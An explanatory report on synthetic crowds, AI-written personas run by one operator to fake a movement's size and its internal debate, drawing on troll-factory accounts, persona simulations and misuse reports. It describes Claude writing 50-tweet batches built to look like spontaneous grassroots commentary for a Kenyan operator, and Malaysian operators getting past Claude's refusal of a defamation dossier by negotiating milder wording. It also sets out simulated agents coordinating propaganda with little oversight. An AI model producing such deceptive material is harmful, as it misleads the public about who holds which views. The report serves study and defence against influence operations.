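# Synthetic crowds: how AI personas can fake a movement's size and its internal debate

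## What a synthetic crowd is and what came before it

A synthetic crowd is a set of AI-written personas, run by one operator, that pass for independent people. A persona is an invented identity with a name, a background and a writing style that an account keeps up over time. The operator, who may be a person, a firm or a state body, controls the personas and sets their aims. Using a synthetic crowd is a new form of astroturfing, organised activity disguised as the spontaneous action of ordinary citizens. It is also a tool of influence operations, which try to shape opinion while hiding their backers or the coordination among their accounts.

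Suppose a county government announces that it will close two small hospitals and build a large one between them, and one operator uses a language model to write all forty replies to the announcement. One persona is a retired nurse who writes in full, careful sentences. Another, a man with a football crest as his profile picture, swears about the old car park. A student worries about the bus. Two personas argue over whether the new building should open in spring or autumn, and another tells them both to grow up. None of them writes that the small hospitals should stay open. A reader comes away thinking that the plan has plenty of local support and that its supporters have at least talked it over.

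The reader has come away with two false impressions. The first is that the movement is large, because forty replies look like forty people, and forty people who bother to write suggest many more who did not. The second is that its members have debated the issue. People who quarrel seem to be making up their own minds, so their agreement on the closures looks like the position that survived the argument. Forty accounts pasting the same slogan would suggest a large movement with no internal debate, and an argument among three accounts would suggest the reverse. Showing that a synthetic crowd can create one of these impressions therefore does not show that it can create the other.

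Both impressions draw on social proof, the tendency to take what many others say or do as evidence of what is right or normal. This is often sensible. If forty people reached the same view separately, their agreement is evidence for it, because all forty are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The value of their agreement depends on source independence, the degree to which speakers reached their views separately rather than from one common source. Forty replies from one operator have no source independence, so the reader learns only what the operator wants. A synthetic consensus is this false appearance that many independent people agree.

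### Tone and position

A message's position is what it holds on the issue. Its tone is its style, emotion, dialect and personal detail. Three invented comments on the hospital plan show how freely one can move without the other:

- "Nine hours my mum sat in that dump. Shut it tomorrow."
- "Having nursed at both sites, I support the merger, provided maternity care moves first."
- "Nine minutes and my mum was seen. Touch that place and I'll chain myself to the door."

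The two comments about a mother could have been written by neighbors, but they take opposite positions. The nurse and the person who waited nine hours sound nothing alike, yet both want the old hospitals closed. The nurse's condition about maternity care is a real difference of opinion, but a minor one that doesn't challenge the closures.

A crowd made up of the nurse, the nine-hour wait and thirty-eight variations on them would have bounded diversity, meaning visible differences of tone or minor opinion within a range that excludes some positions real people hold. Skimming readers easily notice the variety, but the missing position is harder to notice because nothing on the page marks its absence. Bounded diversity is not in itself a sign of fraud, because the members of a real campaign for the new hospital would also agree about the closures and argue about the bus.

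### From production to effect

The forty replies can affect the county only if several things happen in order. The operator has to produce voices that readers take for different people, and that sound varied while staying within a narrow range of opinion. Real people then have to see the replies, which is not guaranteed. Analysts grade this step with the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to rate how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The people who see the replies then have to infer that the movement is large, that it debates freely, or both. Finally, the inference has to affect what they think or do, for example by changing their opinion about the hospitals or leading them to stay away from a protest.

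Any step in the chain can fail. Forty excellent personas accomplish nothing if they only talk to one another, and a reader may believe the crowd is real and still dislike the plan. For a similar reason, Schroeder (2026), whose *IO Factory* simulates AI-run campaigns, argues that analysts cannot identify such campaigns from isolated messages and have to follow them from planning through exposure to interpretation. The early steps are the easiest to demonstrate. According to *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether the campaigns change public opinion is still in question.

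### Paid commenters before language models

People staged debates online before AI personas existed. Marat Burkhard, a blogger from St Petersburg, worked for two months at the Russian "troll factory" on Savushkina Street and described the job to the broadcaster RFE/RL in 2015. His department of twenty people worked in teams of three, commenting on the forums of municipal websites. One member of each team played the "villain" and criticised the authorities to make the thread feel authentic. The other two argued back, one with a picture and one with a link.

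In one assignment, the team had to spread a story that NATO soldiers were fighting in Ukraine's army. Another department supplied the opening post. On the Astrakhan city forum, the villain, posting as Yana24, scoffed at the story and accused Russia of sending mercenaries. The link writer replied angrily with a second report of American soldiers, and the picture writer added a satirical image about Western double standards. The three then moved on to the Biysk and Bryansk forums and the rest of the 35 on their list.

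This is a deliberate attempt to create the impression of debate, but unlike the hospital replies, it includes real opposition. In a thread about Vladimir Putin's visit to a village church at Christmas, the villain wrote that the president had driven the country "straight to hell". The Russian teams voiced the hostile position themselves, rudely, and arranged for it to lose. Members of a crowd with bounded diversity would have disagreed about the church service without discussing the state of the country.

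Burkhard's account is good evidence of how the method worked but poor evidence of its effect. He thought that real people did not read the threads at all. His account also suggests that the quarrel may have been partly a way to fill pages with keywords for search engines to pick up. Each assignment came with keywords that all three writers had to repeat without changing even the grammatical endings.

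The evidence for a Chinese counterpart is less clear. In 2012 the *New Statesman* published an interview by the artist Ai Weiwei with a paid commenter who, according to secondhand accounts, described playing leader, follower and bystander in forum discussions. If so, staged debate was a known technique in China too, but this is one commenter's claim, and the best documentary evidence suggests otherwise.

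That evidence comes from *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017), which analyzes 43,757 posts from a leaked archive of emails to and from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. In the emails, government workers reported the posts they had written under instruction. The researchers sorted a random sample of 200 posts by hand and found none that argued or taunted foreign countries, although they, like journalists and most scholars, had expected the commenters to fight the government's critics. If even 5% of the posts had been of that kind, the chance of drawing such a sample would have been less than one in 28,000. The researchers estimate that about 80% of the posts in the whole archive were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, thanks to revolutionary martyrs and encouragement to work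 hard.

Because the workers may have reported only their cheerful posts, the researchers also collected 167,977 posts, reported or not, from accounts named in the archive. The argumentative share rose only to 6%. In a sample of 100 other counties, argument and taunting each made up about 4% of posts. The argument category includes posts that disagree with an earlier post, which would cover threads like Burkhard's, so staged debate was at most a small part of this work.

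King and colleagues infer that the aim was distraction. The posts came in bursts, some just after events that might have led to protests. When riots broke out in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the district reported hundreds of new posts that evening on subjects such as local economic development. The timing fits the inference well, though the researchers could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone. Russian practice may since have moved in the same direction. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russia's operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about.

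The best-known number in the Chinese study, 448 million government-written posts a year, is less certain than the findings on content. The researchers estimated about 154,000 posts a year for Zhanggong district, calculated a rate per internet user, and applied it first to the province and then to the country. They tested the content of posts in other counties, but the national total depends on Zhanggong's posting rate being typical. They also acknowledge that other bodies, such as the Communist Youth League, may run different kinds of operations.

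They also examined 128 posts by users whom others had accused of working for the government, and found that 65% of the posts argued or taunted. People tended to suspect users who argued, although the hired commenters mostly posted praise.

### The labour in a distinct voice

Fake crowds made up of human commenters were also unconvincing. *Manufacturing Consent in Cyberspace* (Han, 2015) describes a 2008 campaign in the Chinese city of Hengyang, where officials ordered 1,000 replies to one forum thread. Each commenter had to post at least 60 replies under several pseudonyms and avoid empty talk. The thread reached 1,115 replies, but most were similar in format and language, and Han found little sign that the public had joined in. In another case, users who appeared to be in Huizhou, in the far south, and Heihe, on the Russian border, posted an identical sentence under a news report on the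 trial of the politician Bo Xilai.

During the coronavirus outbreak of early 2020, the authorities ordered commenters to "avoid crude patriotism and sarcastic praise", according to leaked documents reported in ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor*. But one document in the leak put the pay in Guangzhou at $25 for an original post of more than 400 characters and one cent for a repost, so one original post cost as much as 2,500 reposts. Quotas also gave workers a reason to repeat themselves. Burkhard had to write 135 comments of at least 200 characters each in a twelve-hour shift, or one every five minutes and twenty seconds. His salary of 45,000 rubles a month, with two days on and two off, comes to a little under 40 US cents a comment.

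Language models change this part of the business most. An early treatment, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), set out the comparison as a simple sum. Say that a worker earning an hourly wage w can write L_h posts in an hour, or review L_r machine-written drafts. Each draft costs c to generate, and a share p of the drafts is good enough to use. Then:

- a post written by hand costs w / L_h;
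- a usable post from the model costs (c + w / L_r) / p.

When c is close to zero, the model is cheaper if L_r / L_h is greater than 1 / p. If only one draft in five is usable, the worker has to read five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. For someone doing Burkhard's job, that would mean reading two or three lines of text in about a minute, which is not hard. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) put the cost of generating one more output at between $0.0006 and $0.024.

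The sum leaves out differences in quality between posts. According to the same cost analysis, human propagandists often fall back on copied text and language models are less prone to, so an operator who switches to a model gets better crowds as well as cheaper ones. A worker in the ninth hour of a shift has to invent the retired nurse and remember how she writes, while a model needs only a few lines of instruction. Burkhard's villain took up a third of a team, but a model can write the villain, both of his opponents and a bored onlooker at almost no extra cost.

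None of this requires the crowd to be autonomous. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write, translate or vary their messages. At the second, many accounts keep distinct identities and promote a shared message, but people still do most of the directing. Agents at the third level adjust their messages and targets with less supervision, and agents at the fourth revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The forty hospital replies need only the second level. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) expects that a single adversary could run thousands of personas, but the 2026 paper finds no clear evidence so far of fully autonomous swarms operating on a large scale.

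Experiments with small models on ordinary computers have produced political messages in the voices of assigned personas at low cost, but Schroeder and colleagues caution that such results do not establish the cost of a whole operation. Someone still has to get the accounts and know, for example, what a nurse in a particular county would plausibly complain about.

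## How one operator runs many AI personas

A language model by itself keeps no record of the replies it writes, so an operator needs additional software to run the hospital supporters for months. The software stores each persona's description and post history, assigns the persona a task, requests text from the model, publishes it, and includes the public's response in the next round. Researchers have built all of these parts and run them together in simulated social networks. Known operations on real platforms use some of these parts, but people still make most of the decisions.

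### Descriptions and memory

A persona's description can be short. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) defined each of eight personas by filling in a form with an ideology, a communication style, a tone, a stance such as agreeing or disagreeing, an age and a gender. One persona was an empathetic moderate, and another was an aggressive, sarcastic voice from the far right. Four models small enough for consumer hardware wrote replies as each persona to 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In every thread, the persona replied separately to the original post and to the comment that the poster had found most convincing, for a total of 11,520 replies.

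A language model then graded each reply from 1 to 5 on how well its style, tone and political stance matched the form. The typical combined score was between 4.1 and 4.3. The choice of persona affected the scores far more than the choice of model, so among models of this size an operator gains more from a better description than from a better model. The personas also seemed able to keep up an argument, and arguing made them more extreme. The grader marked 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right personas' replies to the original post as extreme, depending on the model, and 69% to 85% of their replies to the convincing comment.

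One of the four models that wrote the replies also graded them, though it rated its own replies lowest for fidelity. No human graded the replies, so the scores show that software recognizes the personas, but not that readers would take them for people.

These were single replies, but a persona has to last. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives some idea of what happens over weeks. Its agents are not a synthetic crowd, because they do not pose as humans, but their owners set them up in a similar way. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the owner's text files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. *MoltNet* (2026), an analysis of 148,000 agents over one month, found that their posts matched their declared personas only weakly, and less so the more they interacted. After a post won many upvotes, an agent posted more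 and its content drifted further from its persona. An operator who uses engagement to shape the nurse's next post may therefore end up with a more popular account that no longer sounds like a nurse. The comparison is loose, because the agents' owners on Moltbook had less reason to keep them in character.

Moltbook also shows that a forum can have far more accounts than people behind them. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers got into the forum's database and found 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. A few owners may have had far more, since the forum did not limit how fast anyone could register agents. People could also post while posing as agents. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz describing the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that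 a researcher found that several of the most viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

Operators of real campaigns also use memory to keep their message consistent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of the company's Claude models, describes operators who reused files of doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions and kept shared lists of approved sources. With these files, the people producing the content did not have to coordinate or even know one another. Such a file keeps the position consistent across all the personas, while each persona's own history preserves personal details, such as the nurse's occupation.

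### Roles, posts and feedback

Some operators assign roles once and don't change them. A French advertising agency described in Anthropic's report ran about 70 fake news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the stories.

A program can also direct the roles during the campaign. In the *IO Factory* simulator, which Olejnik built with Schroeder and five other researchers, a manager agent receives summaries of the campaign's progress and sends private guidance to the operator agents, but never posts. The operator agents post, comment, like and follow.

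On each operator agent's turn, the software shows the model part of the agent's feed, and the model picks one action from a permitted list. If the action needs text, a separate request generates it. The software then checks the action against the simulation's rules and publishes it. The campaign moves through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the result, and the manager can send it back to an earlier phase if opinion has not moved far enough.

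### Coordination in a simulated network

Feedback can also go directly to each persona. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put ten operator agents among forty ordinary ones on a simulated version of X. The researchers told the operators to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. Half of the ordinary agents leaned toward the campaign and half against it, and their profiles came from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election. In each round, every agent received the response to its earlier posts along with a new feed.

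The researchers ran the 50-round simulation three times under each of three conditions. In the "goal only" condition, the operators knew nothing about their teammates. In the "teammates named" condition, they had a list of them. In the "joint strategy" condition, they had the list and also met privately every five rounds. At each meeting, every agent proposed three ideas, and a separate agent merged them into five strategies for everyone.

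| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Similarity in meaning of operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Positivity of comments between operators | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
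| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

The researchers measured similarity by using software to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then computing the cosine of the angle between two lists. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The ordinary agents' posts scored between 0.61 and 0.63. A similar calculation on lists of which posts each agent had re-shared gave an overlap of 0.11 among ordinary agents.

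Giving the operators a list of their teammates produced nearly as much coordination as regular meetings, and this result drew the most attention. It is less clear how much of the coordination arose without instruction, because the paper's descriptions conflict. According to the main text, the operators received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to the appendix, the prompt with their teammates' names added explicit instructions for coordination.

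The goal-only condition is cleaner evidence. Agents in that condition did not know who their teammates were, yet 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts, compared with about 18% if they had picked accounts at random. This may simply be because ten agents with the same instructions, all looking for posts with a hashtag that at first only they use, tend to find each other. Even so, an operator would not have to tell each account what to promote.

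The agents did much less to create an impression of debate. Their posts converged, and the more they knew about one another, the friendlier their comments became. In one strategy meeting, an agent proposed that they "rotate focus so each member highlights a different aspect of the narrative", which would vary their posts within a single narrative. But none of the five core strategies from the meetings involved disagreeing. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that Moltbook's agents also hardly ever argued, and according to *MoltNet* they usually dropped out of a conflict instead of escalating it. An operator who wants a quarrel like the ones on Savushkina Street probably has to assign the villain's role in advance.

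*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's own news story, reports that the team later expanded the simulation to 500 agents and found consistent results, but it gives no figures for the larger version. Adding agents would not fix the main limitation, which is that the same language model ran both the operators and the ordinary users. The spread of the hashtag therefore shows how a model responds to its own output. Operators also made up a fifth of the original population, far more than a campaign could expect on a large platform. Ordinary agents re-shared the operators' posts more as coordination increased, but they did not comment more, and the mix of agents that engaged did not become more diverse. Orlando and colleagues point out that an agent could use the hashtag without supporting the campaign.

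### A campaign without step-by-step direction

The main *IO Factory* experiments were much larger, with 1,000 operator agents among 10,000 simulated civilians. According to TechLetters, in *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*, the researchers chose before each run which opinion the campaign should change, in which direction and within what limits. The manager and the operators then chose every action themselves.

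The researchers compared 13 runs that included the campaign with 13 matching runs that did not. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaign raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. In a separate set of runs it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. These numbers depend on a rule for how a civilian's opinion changes after seeing a post:

change = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

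Here p is how persuasive a language model rated the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is how easily that civilian's opinion moves. The weight r shrinks each time the civilian sees the same post again. The researchers set λ, the speed at which opinions change on each topic. The direction in which the post pushes opinion is d, and the model's confidence in its reading of the post is γ.

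A larger λ would have produced larger effects from the same posts, and some shift in the intended direction was almost guaranteed once enough relevant posts reached the civilians. The researchers state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The rule also has no term for how many different people seem to hold a view or whether they argue about it. So although the experiment shows that software can carry a campaign from planning to evaluation, it does not test whether AI personas can create a false impression of a movement's size or its internal debate.

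### A thousand accounts in Malaysia

The best-documented real example is a commercial platform that Anthropic labeled GTG-84005 and cut off in 2026. Anthropic links it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. Its operators used Claude to build software that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts, to rewrite articles for a fake news outlet called Malaysia Pulse, and to produce dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. They presented the platform as a tool against disinformation and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no sign that they got one.

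The targeting system used census data, electoral data and millions of voter records to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. A thousand accounts spread evenly would come to four or five per constituency, which is small for a national movement but could be enough to dominate a quiet local thread.

Much of the software was built to inflate numbers rather than to post as personas. A dashboard setting controlled how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account, though Anthropic does not name who made it. The dashboard recorded engagement in the millions for a senior government official's account. These figures came from the operators' own tools, and Anthropic could not verify them. A company selling influence has a reason to show its clients large numbers, so the dashboard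 is weak evidence that the views existed.

If the views were real, they would have made support look larger without any persona having to say anything. Anthropic describes the fake profiles as reposting and sharing the platform's content and reports no staged arguments among them, so the case is an example of faking a movement's size.

### How much of a swarm exists

Schroeder and colleagues, in the version of their paper that *Science* published in January 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. It keeps persistent identities and memory, and it coordinates toward shared aims while varying tone and content. It adapts in real time to engagement, platform signals and human responses. It needs minimal human oversight, and it can work across platforms. The evidence for these properties is uneven:

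| Property | In real operations | In simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identities and memory | Maintained fake accounts and reused instruction files | Yes |
| Shared aims with varied tone and content | The French network adjusted near-identical articles for different regions | Yes, although the operators' posts converged |
| Real-time adaptation | Dashboards tracked engagement, but there is no clear case of agents adapting on their own | Yes |
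| Minimal human oversight | No clear case at scale | Yes, once people had set the goal |
| Several platforms | The Malaysian operators used X, a news site and YouTube | No, each study used one simulated platform |

The *Science* paper's claims about adaptation and autonomy are mostly forecasts. Swarms "may" learn to improve themselves, for instance by running millions of small tests of different messages and spreading the versions that work. In an earlier version of the paper, Schroeder and colleagues expected human operators to keep steering the agents in the near term.

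In their October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues do not count people who use AI to manage many accounts as a swarm. By that definition, the Malaysian platform was probably not a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues expect hybrid campaigns to come before autonomous ones, with software supplying volume and translation while local people supply political judgment, cultural knowledge and credibility. Models are also weaker in many African languages, and their mistakes can give a persona away. But this weakness also hampers automated moderation, so it does not simply protect speakers of those languages.

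### Where production breaks down

Accounts are harder to multiply than text. The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but had only about 320 X accounts to promote them. Most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025, when the websites were also being set up, and this shared timing helped link them. In Malaysia, the software gave each account a warm-up period before using it, so even a free account took time to prepare. These obstacles can be overcome. Schroeder and colleagues describe a market where private sellers offer anything from inflated follower counts to whole influence operations at very low prices. A hybrid campaign can avoid part of the problem by having influencers or ordinary supporters post AI-written messages from their own accounts.

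Platforms can remove a synthetic crowd after it has formed, but a government may retaliate. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended a network of government-linked accounts, and the government then blocked access to Facebook in the country, according to the October paper. Platforms also have a commercial reason for restraint. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers behind the Southern California simulation, told Ballon that removing bots aggressively could reduce a platform's count of active users.

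A company that supplies the language model can stop a campaign earlier. The 70 French news sites depended on a single Claude account, and Anthropic banned it. Such a ban cuts off that model's text but leaves the accounts on X in place. It also doesn't affect an operator who runs small models locally, as Olejnik did.

Model refusals slow operators down but don't reliably stop them. Claude refused some of the Malaysian requests, including after it identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept building the same thing. Olejnik recorded no refusals in his 11,520 replies, but his personas were arguing about ordinary forum topics, which are less likely to trigger a refusal than a request to defame a named politician.

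Influence operations most often fail because they don't find an audience. Most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. Both the French and the Malaysian networks reached only Category Two on the Breakout Scale, meaning they used several platforms but showed no sign of spreading into real communities. Material reached the most people when state media broadcast it on radio and television to their existing audiences. Anthropic interrupted several of the operations before they could build an audience, so readers can't tell from its record how far those would have spread.

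## How tone can vary while opinion stays narrow

All forty hospital supporters want the old hospitals closed, however different they sound. A crowd's opinions can end up this narrow in three ways. The operator can settle the message in advance and have the model vary only the wording. The model may produce less variety of opinion than real people have, even when the operator asks for a cross-section of the county. Or the personas may copy the disagreements within a real movement, and so omit views missing from that movement. The first is deliberate, but the other two can happen without anyone intending them.

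### A message settled in advance

The form that Olejnik used to define personas has separate fields for tone and stance, so an operator can easily give every persona the same opinion. The operator can enter "supports the closures" forty times and change only the other fields. Combining five tones, four ages and two genders is enough to make forty different personas.

A single operator in Kenya worked in much the same way, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report, which labels the case GTG-54004. Over several sessions, the operator used Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots commentary rather than a coordinated campaign. Claude included a character count for each post, and in several sessions it put the posts on a small interactive page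 where the operator could copy them all at once.

Many of the tweets used hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE and praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the United Opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 general election, and targeted the politician Rigathi Gachagua and the former president Uhuru Kenyatta.

The operator decided the core messages before using Claude, and often also drafted the 50 topics and tweets, asking the model only to refine them and make them sound human. The narrow range of opinion was therefore the operator's choice, and the model added volume and an appearance of authenticity. The same person used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands under the marketing name "SHANKI" or "Elkins Marketer". In one of these jobs, a promotional announcement became a series of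 ordinary-looking tweets with a link in every fifth. The template could serve both a minister and a shop because any political opinions came from the talking points that someone filled in.

Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, although the slant of the tweets suggests sympathy with the ruling coalition. The campaign reached Category One, the lowest level on the Breakout Scale. It stayed on one platform, among fake accounts and local influencers, and did not reach real people. The case is good evidence of how an operator makes one message look like the view of 50 people, but it doesn't show that readers fall for it. It also concerns only the impression of size, since Anthropic describes a unified message about the electricity price appearing in different conversations and mentions no accounts arguing with one another.

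An operator doesn't have to write the drafts, either. According to Ballon, the agents in the Southern California simulation copied approaches that had worked for their teammates. Ballon writes that such conversations seem genuine because every post is slightly different, but the simulation had no human readers who could confirm this.

### Counting styles and positions

A simple measure can express how varied a crowd is. If a share p of the accounts holds each position, the effective number of positions is:

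N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The part inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess the position of an account picked at random. Taking the exponential turns it into a count. If four positions are equally common, N is 4, and if nearly every account holds the same position, N is close to 1. The formula also works for styles.

Suppose that 1,000 accounts support the hospital plan in eight equally common styles. Each style has a share of 1/8, so the effective number of styles is 8. Of the accounts, 700 want the old hospitals closed at once, 200 want them closed when the new one opens, and 100 want them closed only after maternity care has moved. The entropy of these positions is:

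−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802

The exponential of 0.802 is about 2.2, so the crowd has only about 2.2 effective positions, compared with 8 effective styles. If style and position are independent, the two numbers multiply to give nearly 18 effective combinations. A reader of whole messages will therefore see far more variety than there is in the opinions.

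The effective number doesn't show the size of the largest group. A crowd split evenly between two positions has an effective number of 2, and a crowd with 87% in one position and 1% in each of thirteen others has almost the same number, 2.05. For this reason, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), which applies the measure to AI-written metaphors, also reports the largest share.

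It also ignores how far apart the positions are. On a scale from 0 (keep both hospitals) to 10 (close both now), the three shades of support might stand at 10, 9 and 8. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, then separates crowds that the effective number confuses:

| Positions in the crowd | Effective number | Largest share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
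| 70% at 10, 20% at 9, 10% at 8 | 2.2 | 70% | 0.7 |
| One third each at 10, 9 and 8 | 3.0 | 33% | 0.8 |
| 70% at 10, 20% at 5, 10% at 0 | 2.2 | 70% | 3.3 |
| Half at 10, half at 0 | 2.0 | 50% | 5.0 |

Three neighbouring kinds of supporter count as three positions, so measured only by the effective number, they are more diverse than a county split evenly between two sides. The count also depends on how the analyst draws the categories. Grouping all three under "supports the plan" would reduce the count to one but barely change the spread, because the three positions are so close together.

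### Models that agree too much

Suppose the operator asks the model for a realistic cross-section of 1,000 residents of different ages, jobs and parties. The personas will probably still agree with their own side more than real residents do.

The most detailed evidence comes from surveys. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave language models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of people who had answered American surveys, and asked them the same questions. Within each party, the models' answers varied less than the people's answers. The standard deviation was 83% to 91% of the human level for Qwen3.8-27B, about 60% for Gemma-4-26B, and 41% for GPT-6.1-Sol, which the researchers tested on one of the three surveys. A persona introduced as a strong Democrat tended to give the Democratic answer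 to everything, and opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among humans.

The models also exaggerated the gap between the parties, so opinion across a simulated electorate isn't narrow, even though it is too uniform within each party. A one-sided synthetic crowd needs only one side's opinions, so that uniformity would show.

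*Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a comparison of AI-written political personas with human benchmark data. The personas had roughly the right partisan leanings, but they varied too little within each group and reproduced ideological stereotypes. The researchers also ran 1,080 structured dialogues between agents with different personalities to test how rhetorical strategy affects persuasion. The agents' beliefs shifted more than people's beliefs do.

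If personas are too easy to persuade, a crowd that starts narrow could become narrower as its members read one another. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested persuadability more directly in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* They used demographic details and personality scores to build "digital twins" of 341 participants in an earlier experiment. Each twin rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 to 4, saw the same ratings from other people that its human counterpart had seen, and could then change its answer.

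The twins' first answers were distributed significantly differently from the humans' in 10 of the 12 models. Most models without a reasoning step favored the middle of the scale, and all the reasoning models favored strong disagreement. In 11 of the 12 models, the twins then moved toward the people around them more consistently than the humans had, and in eight the difference was statistically significant. The correlation between how far a person's answer was from the others' and how it then changed was about 0.32 for humans and averaged 0.47 for the models without reasoning. One small reasoning model showed no tendency to conform.

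Adding facts about a persona doesn't reliably make its answers more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without up to eight facts about a real American respondent. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, the facts lowered the share of answers that matched the respondent's from 37.0% to 36.6% in one model and raised it from 39.1% to 39.8% in the other. Random guessing would have matched 27.3%. The study measured accuracy rather than variety, and a crowd's opinions could be varied but inaccurate. Still, an operator who adds a religion and an income bracket to the nurse's description shouldn't expect her opinions to become much more like those of a real nurse.

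### Sameness in open-ended writing

The best-known study of sameness in AI writing, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), is less directly about political opinion. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests people had made to a chatbot, many of them for creative writing. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on the same kind of scale used for the posts in the simulation of X.

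When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." An operator who buys access to several models to get a wider range of views may therefore not get one.

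The convergence is real but smaller than these scores make it appear. Jiang and colleagues gave a baseline of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, which usually respond to different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues used answers from 43 of the original models to compare pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. A similarity score also mixes subject, style and opinion, so it cannot by itself show that two comments take the same position.

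Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but answers that listed several metaphors inflated this figure. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, it was 1.9.

Neither study has a human baseline, and people have long compared time to a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use them. *Artificial Hivemind* is therefore good evidence that models repeat themselves, but weak evidence that they hold a narrower range of political positions than people do. The survey comparisons are better evidence of that narrower range.

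### How much variety an operator can restore

Simple changes to the instructions make the text more varied without adding many ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Rewording the request raised the pooled answers' score from 43.7 to 120.2 on a measure of how many directions of meaning they spread across. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. The most common idea's share did fall, from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

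Giving a model a persona varies its opinions more than telling it to be diverse. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 open-ended questions on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Software broke the answers into single opinions and measured the average distance in meaning between them. One sentence naming an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in variety that a full biography did. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently increase variety, and reduced it in three models. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect, as did raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random.

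Still, even a biography of about 150 words raised the average distance in meaning by only 13.6% when the personas answered separately. Opinions can also be far apart in meaning but support the same position. One supporter of the hospital plan may write about infection control and another about parking, though both back the closures. An operator could use occupations to widen the range of reasons, so that the supporters seem thoughtful, without changing the conclusion.

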